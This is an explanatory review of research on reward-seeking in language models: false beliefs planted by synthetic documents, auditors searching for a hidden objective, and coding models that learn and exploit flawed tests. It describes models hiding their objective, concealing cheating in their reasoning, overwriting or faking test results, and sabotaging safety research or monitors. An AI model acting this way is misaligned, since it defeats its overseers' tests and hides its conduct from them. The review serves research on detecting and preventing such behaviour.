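Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on invented documents so that it treats their claims as facts. The researchers first describe a fictional world in which the claims are true. In this experiment's world, an Oxford study had found the 52 errors in reward models across the AI industry, and other laboratories had confirmed them. The researchers stressed in their description that users didn't like the behaviours that reward models favoured.

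Another language model then took one fact at a time, listed kinds of document that might mention it, proposed ideas for each kind and wrote several documents for each idea. This produced 522,670 documents, including paper abstracts, company memos and a food blogger's post about chocolate in fusion cooking. Haiku learned to predict their text, just as a model learns from ordinary web pages in pretraining, the first stage of its training. On multiple-choice questions about the fictional world, the average probability it gave the correct answers rose from 42% to 90%.

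A model could pass such a quiz without using the information anywhere else. So in *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply the technique implants a belief, using 24 false claims and the open model Llama 3.3 70B. After teaching it that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The trained models usually relied on the implanted claims in such tasks and defended them when another model disputed them.

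Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Even for less absurd claims, Slocum and colleagues could train probes that distinguished most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes failed only on the most plausible false events. Claims that reward models have odd preferences contradict little that a language model already knows, so they are probably among the easier claims to make it believe.

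### From knowing the errors to exploiting them

Training Haiku on documents about the reward model's errors hardly changed its behaviour. To make it exploit the errors, Marks and colleagues first used supervised finetuning. They generated the training examples by telling the document-trained model to maximize its reward model score and to plan each reply in a hidden scratchpad. They then deleted the instruction and the scratchpad, which left ordinary requests paired with replies that exploited the errors. They also tried to remove every example in which one of the five held-out errors could have come up. For instance, they removed all Spanish replies because one held-out error was a preference for colour words in Spanish replies. This filtering left 74,177 examples.

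Next, during reinforcement learning, another language model checked each reply and gave a reward for every trained error the reply exploited. The researchers didn't include a real reward model because real ones penalize these behaviours.

This stage also taught the model to hide its objective. According to the documents, reward models give extremely low scores to any admission that errors in training affect a model's behaviour, and the researchers made this one of the 47 trained errors. Before reinforcement learning, the model mentioned reward models in 23% of its answers when asked why it used an unusual naming style in Python code. On new prompts designed to expose the objective, reinforcement learning cut such admissions from 39% to 3%.

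### The five errors it had only read about

In the documents, the five held-out preferences were for colour words in Spanish replies, compliments to the user in Chinese replies, extra rhymes about the task after a poem, advice to call 911 at the end of legal discussions, and environmental discussions that leave out climate change. The table shows how often the model exploited an error when it had the opportunity:

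| Stage | 47 trained errors | 5 held-out errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After supervised finetuning | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The starting rates aren't zero because an ordinary model sometimes does these things anyway. Each figure is uncertain by two to four percentage points.

A model that had learned 47 separate habits would have no reason to acquire five more. The only link between a colour word in Spanish and advice to call 911 is the belief that reward models score both highly. The natural explanation is that training strengthened a general tendency to please reward models, which is a form of reward-seeking.

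To test whether training on so many quirks was enough to make the model quirky in general, the researchers repeated the training without the documents. The model then exploited the held-out errors only 20% of the time, so the other 25 percentage points depended on what it had read in the documents.

A second worry was that the filter had missed some examples of the held-out behaviours, and a manual review did find a few. Marks and colleagues therefore ran another version without supervised finetuning, and exploitation of the held-out errors still rose. This doesn't quite settle the matter, because reinforcement learning could still reward a held-out behaviour that appeared in the same reply as a trained one. But the two would tend to appear together only if the model already associated them, and the researchers think the most likely association is that both please reward models.

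Alternatively, the model may have treated the documents as a style guide and learned to follow it without caring about scores. In a test that bears on this, the researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a new preference, such as a fondness for blocks of code, and asked about a different article. Over training, the model became more likely to adopt the preference when the article attributed it to reward models than when it attributed it to groups such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that this gap grew by 11 percentage points. However, a smaller gap also appeared in the model that had never read the documents, and Marks and colleagues couldn't explain why.

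Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, made the model exploit held-out errors more often. Supervised finetuning on only the better replies made it exploit them less often, and the researchers suspect this was because their filter left in examples where a held-out behaviour would have fitted but didn't appear, which taught the model to avoid it. Preferences introduced in news articles had little effect on Llama. The result for errors described in training has therefore held up in a second model, but the evidence that a model will keep picking up new preferences of reward models is weaker.

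### Four teams look for the objective

Researchers trained the model mainly to give auditors something to find. Four teams, who didn't know how it had been trained, looked for concerning behaviour and its causes. To succeed, a team had to attribute the behaviour to the supposed errors in reward models and identify more than 90% of those errors.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Researcher-hours |
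|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Model internals and training data | An internal feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model internals and training data | Odd behaviour, then an internal feature | 31 |
| 3 | The same, but no sparse autoencoders | Leading prompts, then a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Not found | More than 70 |

Sparse autoencoders are networks that break a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the training text that activates it most. A member of the first team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the active features, and found the invented documents through one of them. These documents made up only one in 10,000 of the texts in the pretraining data supplied to the teams.

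The third team wrote the beginning of the model's reply as if the model were planning in a hidden scratchpad what not to mention. Some of the continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team search terms. The team had already found the documents slightly earlier by searching for an invented person's name, but that was luck and is unlikely to happen in a real audit.

All three successful teams relied on finding the documents. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) calls access to training data crucial, and the one team without it failed and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. That team couldn't rule out that the developers had trained each behaviour directly, whereas the other teams could see that some of the behaviours were missing from the training conversations. But four teams of different sizes are too few to rank the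 methods.

The first team's quick success is also weaker evidence for the value of reading a model's internals than it first seemed. The researchers later found that an ordinary search for text of similar meaning, using the same sentence, would have found the documents without access to the model. Features were more useful when the search started from the behaviour itself. Searching the training data for a recipe with misplaced chocolate finds other recipes, but features linked to reward model errors were active while the model wrote such a recipe.

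Anthropic says that switching these features on and off showed that they caused the behaviour. The paper is more cautious. Changing the features had large effects, but strengthening one sometimes made the behaviour less likely, and the researchers didn't know why.

In the Llama version, a single feature was active when the model exploited many different errors, from unnecessary decimal places to unwanted film recommendations, and when it read the documents. This fits the idea of a common cause, but the feature was also active for chemistry and technology in general. A newer method, *Diff Mining* (2026), compares the scores that models give to possible next tokens. When applied to a model with this hidden objective, it picked out words such as "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "chocolate", which point to individual errors, and "AI", which points to their common theme.

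### Documents that discuss reward hacking without showing it

Marks and colleagues used both documents and rewards to change their model's behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether documents alone could change a model's behaviour. One set of documents described a world in which Claude always cheats when it can and its training environments are easy to exploit. The other set described a world in which Claude never cheats, the environments are secure, and doing what the user wants is the best way to earn reward. Neither set contained examples of cheating.

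The researchers trained several pretrained models on one set or the other and then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults. The table shows the results for the two most capable models:

| Model and measure | Before | After documents about cheating | After documents about honesty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Largest model: reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
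| Largest model: reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku: reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku: reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The pattern didn't hold for every model, since one smaller model didn't cheat more after the first set and another didn't cheat less after the second. The honest version of the largest model cheated less often but reasoned about reward more often, probably because some of its documents presented honest work as the way to earn reward. A belief about the grader can therefore increase reward-seeking and improve behaviour at the same time.

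Further training removed most of the harm. After a brief stage that rewarded only correct formatting, the Haiku model trained on documents about cheating tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of coding problems, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither set. More realistic training, by supervised finetuning or by reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless replies, reduced this rate to zero or nearly zero. It also removed the increase in deception in all but one case, where a slight increase remained. Some smaller effects remained, including slightly more reward hacking and, after some kinds of training, more agreement with users' political views.

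Suppressing the behaviour did not always remove the tendency behind it. Hu and colleagues gave some models supervised training, after which they rarely reasoned about reward, and then trained them in a simple environment that rewarded both honest and cheating solutions. All of these models began to cheat more, but those that had earlier been trained on text about cheating reasoned about reward much more often than the rest. The same signal led to similar behaviour but different reasoning, depending on the text the models had been trained on.

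The documents described Claude's character as well as its training environments, so some of the effect may have come from the model acting out a description of itself rather than from a belief about its evaluation signal. Models can also act out descriptions of AI in general. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models from scratch and varied about 1% of the text. With ordinary text, a model chose the harmful option in 45% of test scenarios. Adding stories and articles about badly behaved AI raised this to 51%, while adding ones about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

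### When rewards and examples contradict the documents

In both Anthropic studies, two models received the same kind of training but behaved differently because they had been given different texts. A model's behavior can therefore depend on what it believes about its evaluation signal as well as on the signal itself. How much the belief matters depends on whether later training contradicts it.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a fictional trading company. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximize profit. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, as going to the coin and going right did in CoinRun. When the motives later conflicted, the models that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the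 time, and those that had read about maximizing profit chose profit 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that put profit above the charter. The charter models followed the charter only 13% of the time after this change, though they still explained and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. In a test with another model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised finetuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

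Baines and colleagues also ran a test similar to the one with the five held-out errors. They trained models on examples of five of the charter's seven rules and tested them on the other two. Reading about the charter raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. So models can apply rules they have only read about, but not reliably.

### An objective built in by design

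Marks and colleagues built the hidden objective into the model themselves, which is the obvious objection to the study, but they had good reason to, since they needed to know the right answer to judge the auditors. They told the model exactly which errors reward models make, in documents that also discussed models exploiting such errors. They took their examples from a model instructed to maximize its score, and then rewarded the model being trained for exploiting the errors. The version without supervised finetuning shows that the examples weren't essential.

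The study shows that a language model can learn a general aim of pleasing its grader and apply it to cases that training never rewarded. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces this aim, or how often. Ordinary rewards mostly favour doing the task, and the model isn't given a list of the grader's mistakes. It would have to discover the mistakes and connect them with the grader, and even then a few separate habits might earn as much reward as the general aim.

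The trading company experiment suggests one reason to take this possibility seriously. A false belief about a grader should fade when the rewards contradict it, as they would have here if the researchers had used a real reward model. But if a model correctly believes that its grader has a flaw, exploiting the flaw will earn more reward, so training will strengthen the model's tendency to act on that belief. Coding models can acquire such beliefs without any invented documents, because the tests that grade them often have real flaws.

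## Coding models that learned their tests' flaws before exploiting them

In June 2026, Beigi, Jin and Huang published a study of what a model learns from flawed tests before it begins to cheat. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter coding model, on programming tasks whose tests had three known flaws, each of which let wrong programs pass. They also ran complete tests to see which programs really worked, but did not use those results in the reward.

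A program counted as cheating if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on the flawed tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones. During training, the pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86%. The true success rate peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%, so the model stopped solving many problems that it had been solving honestly.

The boat-racing agent also abandoned its real task for points, but it couldn't answer questions about the scoring. The researchers could ask a language model whether a program was correct and whether a test would accept it, so they could track its knowledge of the tests separately from its behaviour.

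### How GRPO compares answers

The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the algorithm gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The advantage replaces (reward − baseline) in the policy-gradient formula. The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group vary. PPO calculates its advantages using a critic, typically a second network about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a lot of memory. But according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath*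 sampled 64 answers per question.

With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, a group of eight programs gets these advantages:

| Programs that pass | Advantage if it passes | Advantage if it fails |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If seven honest attempts at a hard problem fail and one cheating program passes, the cheating program gets an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. If seven honest programs pass an easy problem and the eighth passes by cheating, all eight get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and training does nothing to discourage the cheating.

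### Three abilities and three ways to measure them

Beigi and colleagues tracked three abilities that a model might need in order to exploit flawed tests deliberately:

| Ability | What they asked the model about a program |
|---|---|
| Judging correctness | Does it solve the intended task? |
| Predicting what the tests accept | Would a limited set of tests accept it, and what might they miss? |
| Reasoning about the gap | Is there a concrete way it could pass the tests while failing the task? |

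The researchers put these questions to checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. They gave every checkpoint the same tasks and programs, without any test results. They also looked for the three abilities in the reasoning the model wrote while working on its own programs. Two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers and the reasoning from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as showing the ability.

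The remaining measure used the model's internal activity. For each ability, the researchers used the scored answers from step 200 of training to find a direction in that activity that separated high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. They then applied the same directions to other checkpoints, much like probes.

The directions distinguished new examples well, with AUCs between 0.85 and 0.90, where guessing gives 0.5. The AUCs were still between 0.81 and 0.86 on flaws that the researchers left out when fitting the directions. A list of memorized tricks would be unlikely to produce that result, so the directions captured something common to different flaws.

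### Knowledge before cheating

The abilities appeared well before cheating became common. The table shows the approximate training step at which each one passed a threshold of 0.25:

| Ability | Internal activity | Direct questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting what the tests accept | 43 | 47 |
| Reasoning about the gap | 96 | 103 |

Sustained cheating began at about step 164, when the model first cheated in at least a quarter of its programs in two consecutive evaluations. The last of the three abilities had appeared about 60 steps earlier.

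Internal activity's small lead over direct questions is less impressive, because the researchers fitted the directions to scores from those questions. The two measures therefore aren't independent, and a threshold of 0.25 may not mean the same thing for both. Internal activity's lead over cheating is much larger and doesn't depend on this comparison.

The "judging correctness" scores also measured how clear and specific a verdict was more than whether it was right. The judges were instructed not to use test results, so a confident wrong verdict could score well. At step 40, after this ability had supposedly appeared, the model's reasoning still defended 82% of a fixed set of cheating programs as correct. By step 200 it defended only 14% and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. The model probably became ready to pass judgement at step 27, and it judged cheating programs accurately only later.

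When direct questions showed that the model could identify how a program exploited the tests, its written reasoning left this out about a third of the time. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model learned to identify these exploits later and less completely than it did.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap of this kind. Hu and colleagues used a similar set-up, including GRPO and the same 14-billion-parameter model, but first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in tests. In its written reasoning, the model hid or disguised about 30% of its cheating. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B hid nearly all of theirs, although the reward didn't require any of the models to conceal anything.

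Both studies rely on language models as judges. Beigi and colleagues had 600 of the scores checked by people, who agreed with 92% of them. In Hu and colleagues' study, three model judges classified 30% to 35% of the cheating as hidden or disguised, while a person who labelled a sample of the same cases classified 24% that way. An error of that size could shift the point at which an ability seems to appear by some steps, but it would be unlikely to close a gap of 60 steps.

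### Why cheating displaced honest programs

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) explains when a model that gets nearly half its programs right will cheat instead of continuing to improve. It analyses a simplified form of training in which a fixed checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The expected reward is the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of a wrong answer that passes, so shifting probability from one to the other doesn't change the reward.

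The balance between them can still shift, because each update also changes how likely the model is to give other answers. Moya and colleagues show that

growth of log(cheating / correct) = p(1 − p) × (leakage + bias)

where p is the chance that the checker accepts an answer. Leakage is positive if the parameter changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour cheating over correct answers, and it can be negative. Bias is never negative. It arises because cheating contributes to the update in proportion to its share of accepted answers, so the more the model cheats, the more training reinforces cheating.

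The simplest case has one correct answer, one cheating answer and one that the checker rejects, each with its own adjustable preference. Leakage is then −1, and bias is twice the share of accepted answers that cheat. Whichever accepted answer is more common extends its lead, so cheating grows relative to the correct answer only if it already makes up more than half of what the checker accepts.

Training would therefore favor honest programs on easy problems and cheating on hard ones. But a neural network shares parameters across problems, so after learning to cheat on problems it couldn't solve, the model may have begun to cheat on ones it could. That would explain the fall in true success from 49% to 12%. Breaking down the results by difficulty would test this, since cheating should appear first on the hardest problems.

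*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) provides some experimental support. The researchers trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard coding problems and let them alter the tests. When the problems were easier, Llama still settled into cheating, but Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly. The lower the researchers set the limit on how many correct programs could contribute to each update, the sooner both models turned to cheating.

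The order of events in their study was different. Both models tried to cheat from the first step and mostly failed, because the tests they wrote contained checks that their own programs couldn't pass. After about ten steps they switched to trying to solve the problems, and after about 25 they returned to cheating, this time with a method that worked. This happened with all five random seeds. A model can therefore start trying to cheat before it knows how, if the opportunity is obvious enough. The sequence Beigi and colleagues described may apply only where exploiting a flaw takes some understanding of the tests.

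Wu and Tang also disagree about what happens inside the models. They used pairs of sentences unrelated to code to find directions for shortcut-taking, deception and awareness of being evaluated. The shortcut direction separated cheating from other attempts with an AUC of 0.97, and the other two tracked cheating less closely. Wu and Tang conclude that the models represented cheating mainly as an opportunistic shortcut rather than a strategy aimed at an evaluator.

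The two accounts can be reconciled. Whether a model means to solve the problem or to cheat, it can know that something will check its program, so there is no reason to expect general awareness of evaluation to rise with cheating. Beigi and colleagues measured the more specific ability to tell what the tests would accept and why. A model could use that knowledge to take a shortcut without thinking about the people who wrote the tests.

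### Predicting when cheating will start

Beigi and colleagues combined the three abilities into one knowledge score. They took a fixed set of wrong programs that passed the flawed tests and calculated the share for which the model's answers showed all three. The score was about 0.15 in an honest model. It passed 0.35 at about step 124, roughly 40 steps before sustained cheating began. The score eventually levelled off at about 0.77, while cheating levelled off at 65%.

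To see whether the score added anything to simply watching for cheating, the researchers grouped 200 checkpoints from before the onset of sustained cheating. The table shows how often the model was cheating 20 steps later:

| Cheating now | Low knowledge score | Medium | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| Intermediate | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A model that hardly cheated but had a high knowledge score went on to cheat more than one that cheated fairly often but had a low score. Timing may explain some of this, because the knowledge score rises over training. Among checkpoints with the same amount of cheating, those with high scores probably tend to come later and to be closer to the point where cheating rises sharply. A comparison at the same training step, across runs that learned at different speeds, would be more convincing.

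To use the score as a warning, developers would also need to find some cheating programs first. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone can't guarantee this, even if it includes the model's parameters and every reward. Suppose all the accepted answers are correct in one world and some are wrong in another, but the checker accepts the same answers in both. Training would produce the same record in both worlds, so no monitor using only that record could tell them apart. Beigi and colleagues used complete tests to identify the wrong programs. A developer without such tests could have people examine some of the programs that pass.

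### When the tests changed

At about step 180, when 40% of programs were cheating and the knowledge score was 0.74, the researchers made several copies of the model and continued training each with a different reward. They didn't tell the copies that anything had changed.

In three copies, they repaired two of the flaws and left one. After 60 steps, between 49% and 61% of the programs in each copy were exploiting the remaining flaw, which accounted for 85% to 91% of the cheating in that copy. The model had adapted to the tests it now faced. As before, it became better at explaining the flaw before it exploited it more often, this time by 12 to 17 steps.

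Another copy received rewards based on whether its programs really worked. Cheating fell from 40% to 6% in 20 steps and then to 3%, and honest success recovered towards 49%. The knowledge score stayed near 0.73. A copy trained on tests with all three flaws repaired also ended at 0.73. Both copies could therefore still explain how to pass the flawed tests when doing so no longer earned a reward.

Correct rewards penalize a cheating program, but they don train the model to forget why the program would have passed a flawed test. Judging whether a program works and predicting what a test will catch may even help with honest programming. Brown and Young's maze agents likewise kept preferring a shape after training stopped rewarding it.

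After 80 steps of correct rewards, the researchers brought the flawed tests back. Sustained cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The researchers consider this consistent with the model having retained its knowledge of the flaws, but the explanation may be simpler. About 3% of programs still cheated after the correct rewards, so training could reinforce cheating as soon as the flawed tests returned. Early in the original training, there may have been very few successful cheats to reinforce.

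Another copy, trained on random rewards, could help separate these explanations. Over 70 steps, its knowledge score fell back to about 0.15, while behaviour that looked like cheating stayed between 4% and 7%. It therefore appeared to cheat at least as much as the copy trained on correct rewards, but had far less measured knowledge. If the researchers restored the flawed tests for this copy too, a slow return to cheating would suggest that knowledge had made the difference.

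Random rewards could also have damaged the copy more broadly. GRPO would give each program an advantage unrelated to its quality, so the updates would have no useful direction on average and would only add noise. That noise might weaken the copy's coding or its ability to answer questions clearly, and either would lower its knowledge score. The comparison would be fair only if the copy could still program about as well as before.

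### Removing the three directions

The forecasts and switches in reward show that the model's knowledge and cheating are related, but not that it uses that knowledge to cheat. To test this, Beigi and colleagues removed all three directions from the model's internal activity, and cheating fell by 26 percentage points. Removing random directions, or directions fitted to shuffled labels, had less effect, and strengthening the three directions increased cheating.

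The intervention barely affected the model's general coding ability. Its accuracy on a measure of coding without an evaluator fell from 61% to 59%, whereas removing a direction associated with success at coding reduced it to 44%. This is better evidence than Xu and colleagues had for their value neurons, since switching those off destroyed much of the model's ability to do maths.

However, removing the directions led to more ordinary failures rather than honest successes. The model also wrote fewer programs that were honest but narrowly tailored to the tests. The directions seem to help the model write programs with the tests in mind, whether or not it exploits a flaw. Beigi and colleagues therefore say the directions help cause behaviour that depends on the evaluator, and don't recommend removing them as a cure for cheating.

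Developers could also use an internal direction during training, as Wu and Tang did by reducing the reward for programs with high shortcut scores.

### Other models and other tests

Beigi and colleagues repeated the training with other open models. The table shows some of their results at the end of training:

| Model | Knowledge score | Cheating |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.10 | 8% |
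| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.62 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.78 | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.82 | 48% |

Among the Qwen models, both knowledge of the tests' flaws and cheating increased with model size. Three sizes are too few to show whether there is a sharp threshold, and a very small model may be unable to write a successful cheat or answer questions about one. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the base versions of Qwen, OLMo and Llama all cheated in 45% to 50% of cases, so the cheating isn't limited to one family.

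Whether models learn to cheat seems to depend on the tests. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle, combining a set of numbers to reach a target. The models wrote their answers as code and could also cheat the program that checked them. When trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The rest got better at the puzzle, although cheating would have earned the same reward.

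A few examples of cheating could lead some honest models to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues finetuned the six honest models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, of which 1.2% happened to cheat. The models still almost never cheated at first, but during reinforcement learning the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90%. Llama 3.1 8B stayed honest, whereas the Llama 3 models in Beigi and colleagues' study had learned to cheat often.

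Even when a test has a flaw, training can reinforce cheating only after the model has cheated successfully. Whether that happens depends on how hard the honest task is, how easy the flaw is to exploit and what the model has seen before. Beigi and colleagues studied only coding, with a small set of flaws chosen in advance. A model trained on a person's judgements might not go through the same stages, because a person's mistakes are less regular than a program's.

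### Knowing what a grader accepts without valuing it

The copy trained on correct rewards knew roughly as much as before but cheated in only 3% of its programs. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest knowledge score of the models in the size and family comparisons, but it cheated less than the other instruction-tuned models. Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety training partly held back its cheating. Instruction tuning may also make a model better at giving the clear, detailed answers that the judges score highly. On either explanation, a high score shows what a model can work out about its tests but not what it will do with that knowledge.

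The direct questions also asked about a program as if someone else had submitted it, which can affect a model's answers. Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a prompt that described the flaws and condemned exploiting them. When later asked factual questions about methods of cheating, the model correctly identified them as cheating. But when asked about using the same methods itself, it often described them as ways to prevent cheating. A model may therefore recognize an exploit without applying that judgement to its own work.

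Beigi and colleagues' model came to acknowledge that cheating programs were wrong, and its use of the three directions suggests that its knowledge of the tests affected what it wrote. This fits the broad definition of reward-seeking, in which a model acts on beliefs about what its grader rewards. The evidence that the model valued a high score is weaker, because ordinary reinforcement would also make it switch to whichever flaw still earned reward.

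In these experiments the rewards changed, but the model had to discover this through training. A model that cared about passing could respond to simply being told about a change. If its developers told it that the flaws had been repaired, it should stop using them before any further training, and if they told it about an unfamiliar flaw, it should try to exploit that one. A model with only a habit of cheating would behave as before in both cases.

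## When learning to cheat changes conduct elsewhere

Beigi and colleagues measured cheating only on programming tasks, so their results can't show whether a model that learns to cheat on tests also behaves worse in other ways. In some other experiments, models that learned to cheat did behave worse elsewhere. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

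### From insecure code to bad advice

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, finetuned language models on requests for Python code and replies containing undisclosed security flaws. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after this training, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

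In two control experiments, models trained on secure code behaved normally, and so did models trained on the same insecure code when the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the bad conduct. Betley and colleagues suggested that secretly inserting flaws into someone's program implies malicious intent, whereas supplying them on request doesn't.

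*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) finetuned models on more than a thousand short examples of cheating on harmless tasks. In one, a user asks for a glossary of financial terms and says that more terms will make it better, and the reply pads the list by defining both "inflation" and "price inflation". The models then cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, and some also became misaligned in unrelated ways.

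Harmless training examples can also cause misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on odd tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This produced some emergent misalignment, but finetuning on popular tastes did not.

A model could fit the insecure code by changing only how it writes code, so it is not obvious why the change spreads. Soligo and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that models can learn this narrow change if training penalizes changes elsewhere, but that the general change fits the training data better and is more robust to disturbance. The CoinRun agent had a similar bias towards one of two goals that both fitted its training levels.

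### Cheating in Anthropic's own coding environments

In all these experiments, the models imitated replies that someone else had chosen. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train a real Claude model.

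The model first learned three ways to cheat, from synthetic document finetuning in one version of the experiment and from the system prompt in the other. It could end the program before the tests ran, return an object that compared as equal to any answer, or alter the test report so that failures appeared as passes. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model whenever its program passed.

As the model learned to cheat, its conduct also worsened on tests unrelated to the coding tasks. It pretended to share its developers' aims, sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and reasoned about harmful goals. Reading about the exploits wasn't enough to cause this. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that documents about the exploits had no effect on the model's initial conduct when they made up only 1% of the text it read.

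Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled chats. This removed the misconduct from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which the model uses tools and acts over several steps. A model that behaved well only in chats would have done as well on the training prompts as one that behaved well everywhere. Safety training on a wider range of situations worked better.

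Dubiński and colleagues found an even sharper split in GPT-4o after finetuning it on a mixture of insecure code and helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples contained insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, so a test using only those questions would have made it look safe. When the system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, 25% were misaligned.

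### A partial replication with open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude or Anthropic's coding environments, so the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes this second experiment, which used two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, competitive programming problems, and the same three exploits.

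When the system prompt described the exploits and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most runs. When the models knew about the exploits only from documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows how often the models misbehaved in three tests after learning to cheat. The prompted runs had some of the highest rates.

| Model | Source of the exploits | Open-ended questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
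|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 2.1% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 1.2% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 1.3% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 2.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 3.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 2.1% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 2.7% | 15% | 15% |

Some of these rates are alarming, but they vary widely between tests and between runs of the same model. Cheating also didn't cause all of the misconduct. Unlike Anthropic, Golechha and colleagues found that the documents alone made two of the four models behave worse, though they hadn't mixed the documents with ordinary text. A control version of Olmo 7B also drifted towards misconduct during reinforcement learning, even with its exploits disabled.

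The size of the KL penalty, which discourages drift from the starting model, may also matter. With a larger penalty, Olmo models still cheated, but their written reasoning more often looked like a real attempt to solve the problem, and they showed less misconduct elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues suggest that these models had memorized the exploits and no longer needed to reason about cheating. The comparison covered only a few runs, so the finding is tentative but worth following up.

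### Cheating that spread only partly

Researchers working with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went further in 2026 and trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a large and varied set of coding environments with flawed graders. Both models found exploits without being given hints or documents about cheating. In one environment designed to resist simple tricks, GPT-OSS replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before trying something.

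The habit carried over to some new environments, where both models tried more exploits than before training and succeeded more often. They also sought reward more often in some tests of reward-seeking. But they did much worse in other environments where the researchers had expected them to cheat every time. They tended to stop after trying the first exploit they thought of, or they misjudged what the grader would reward.

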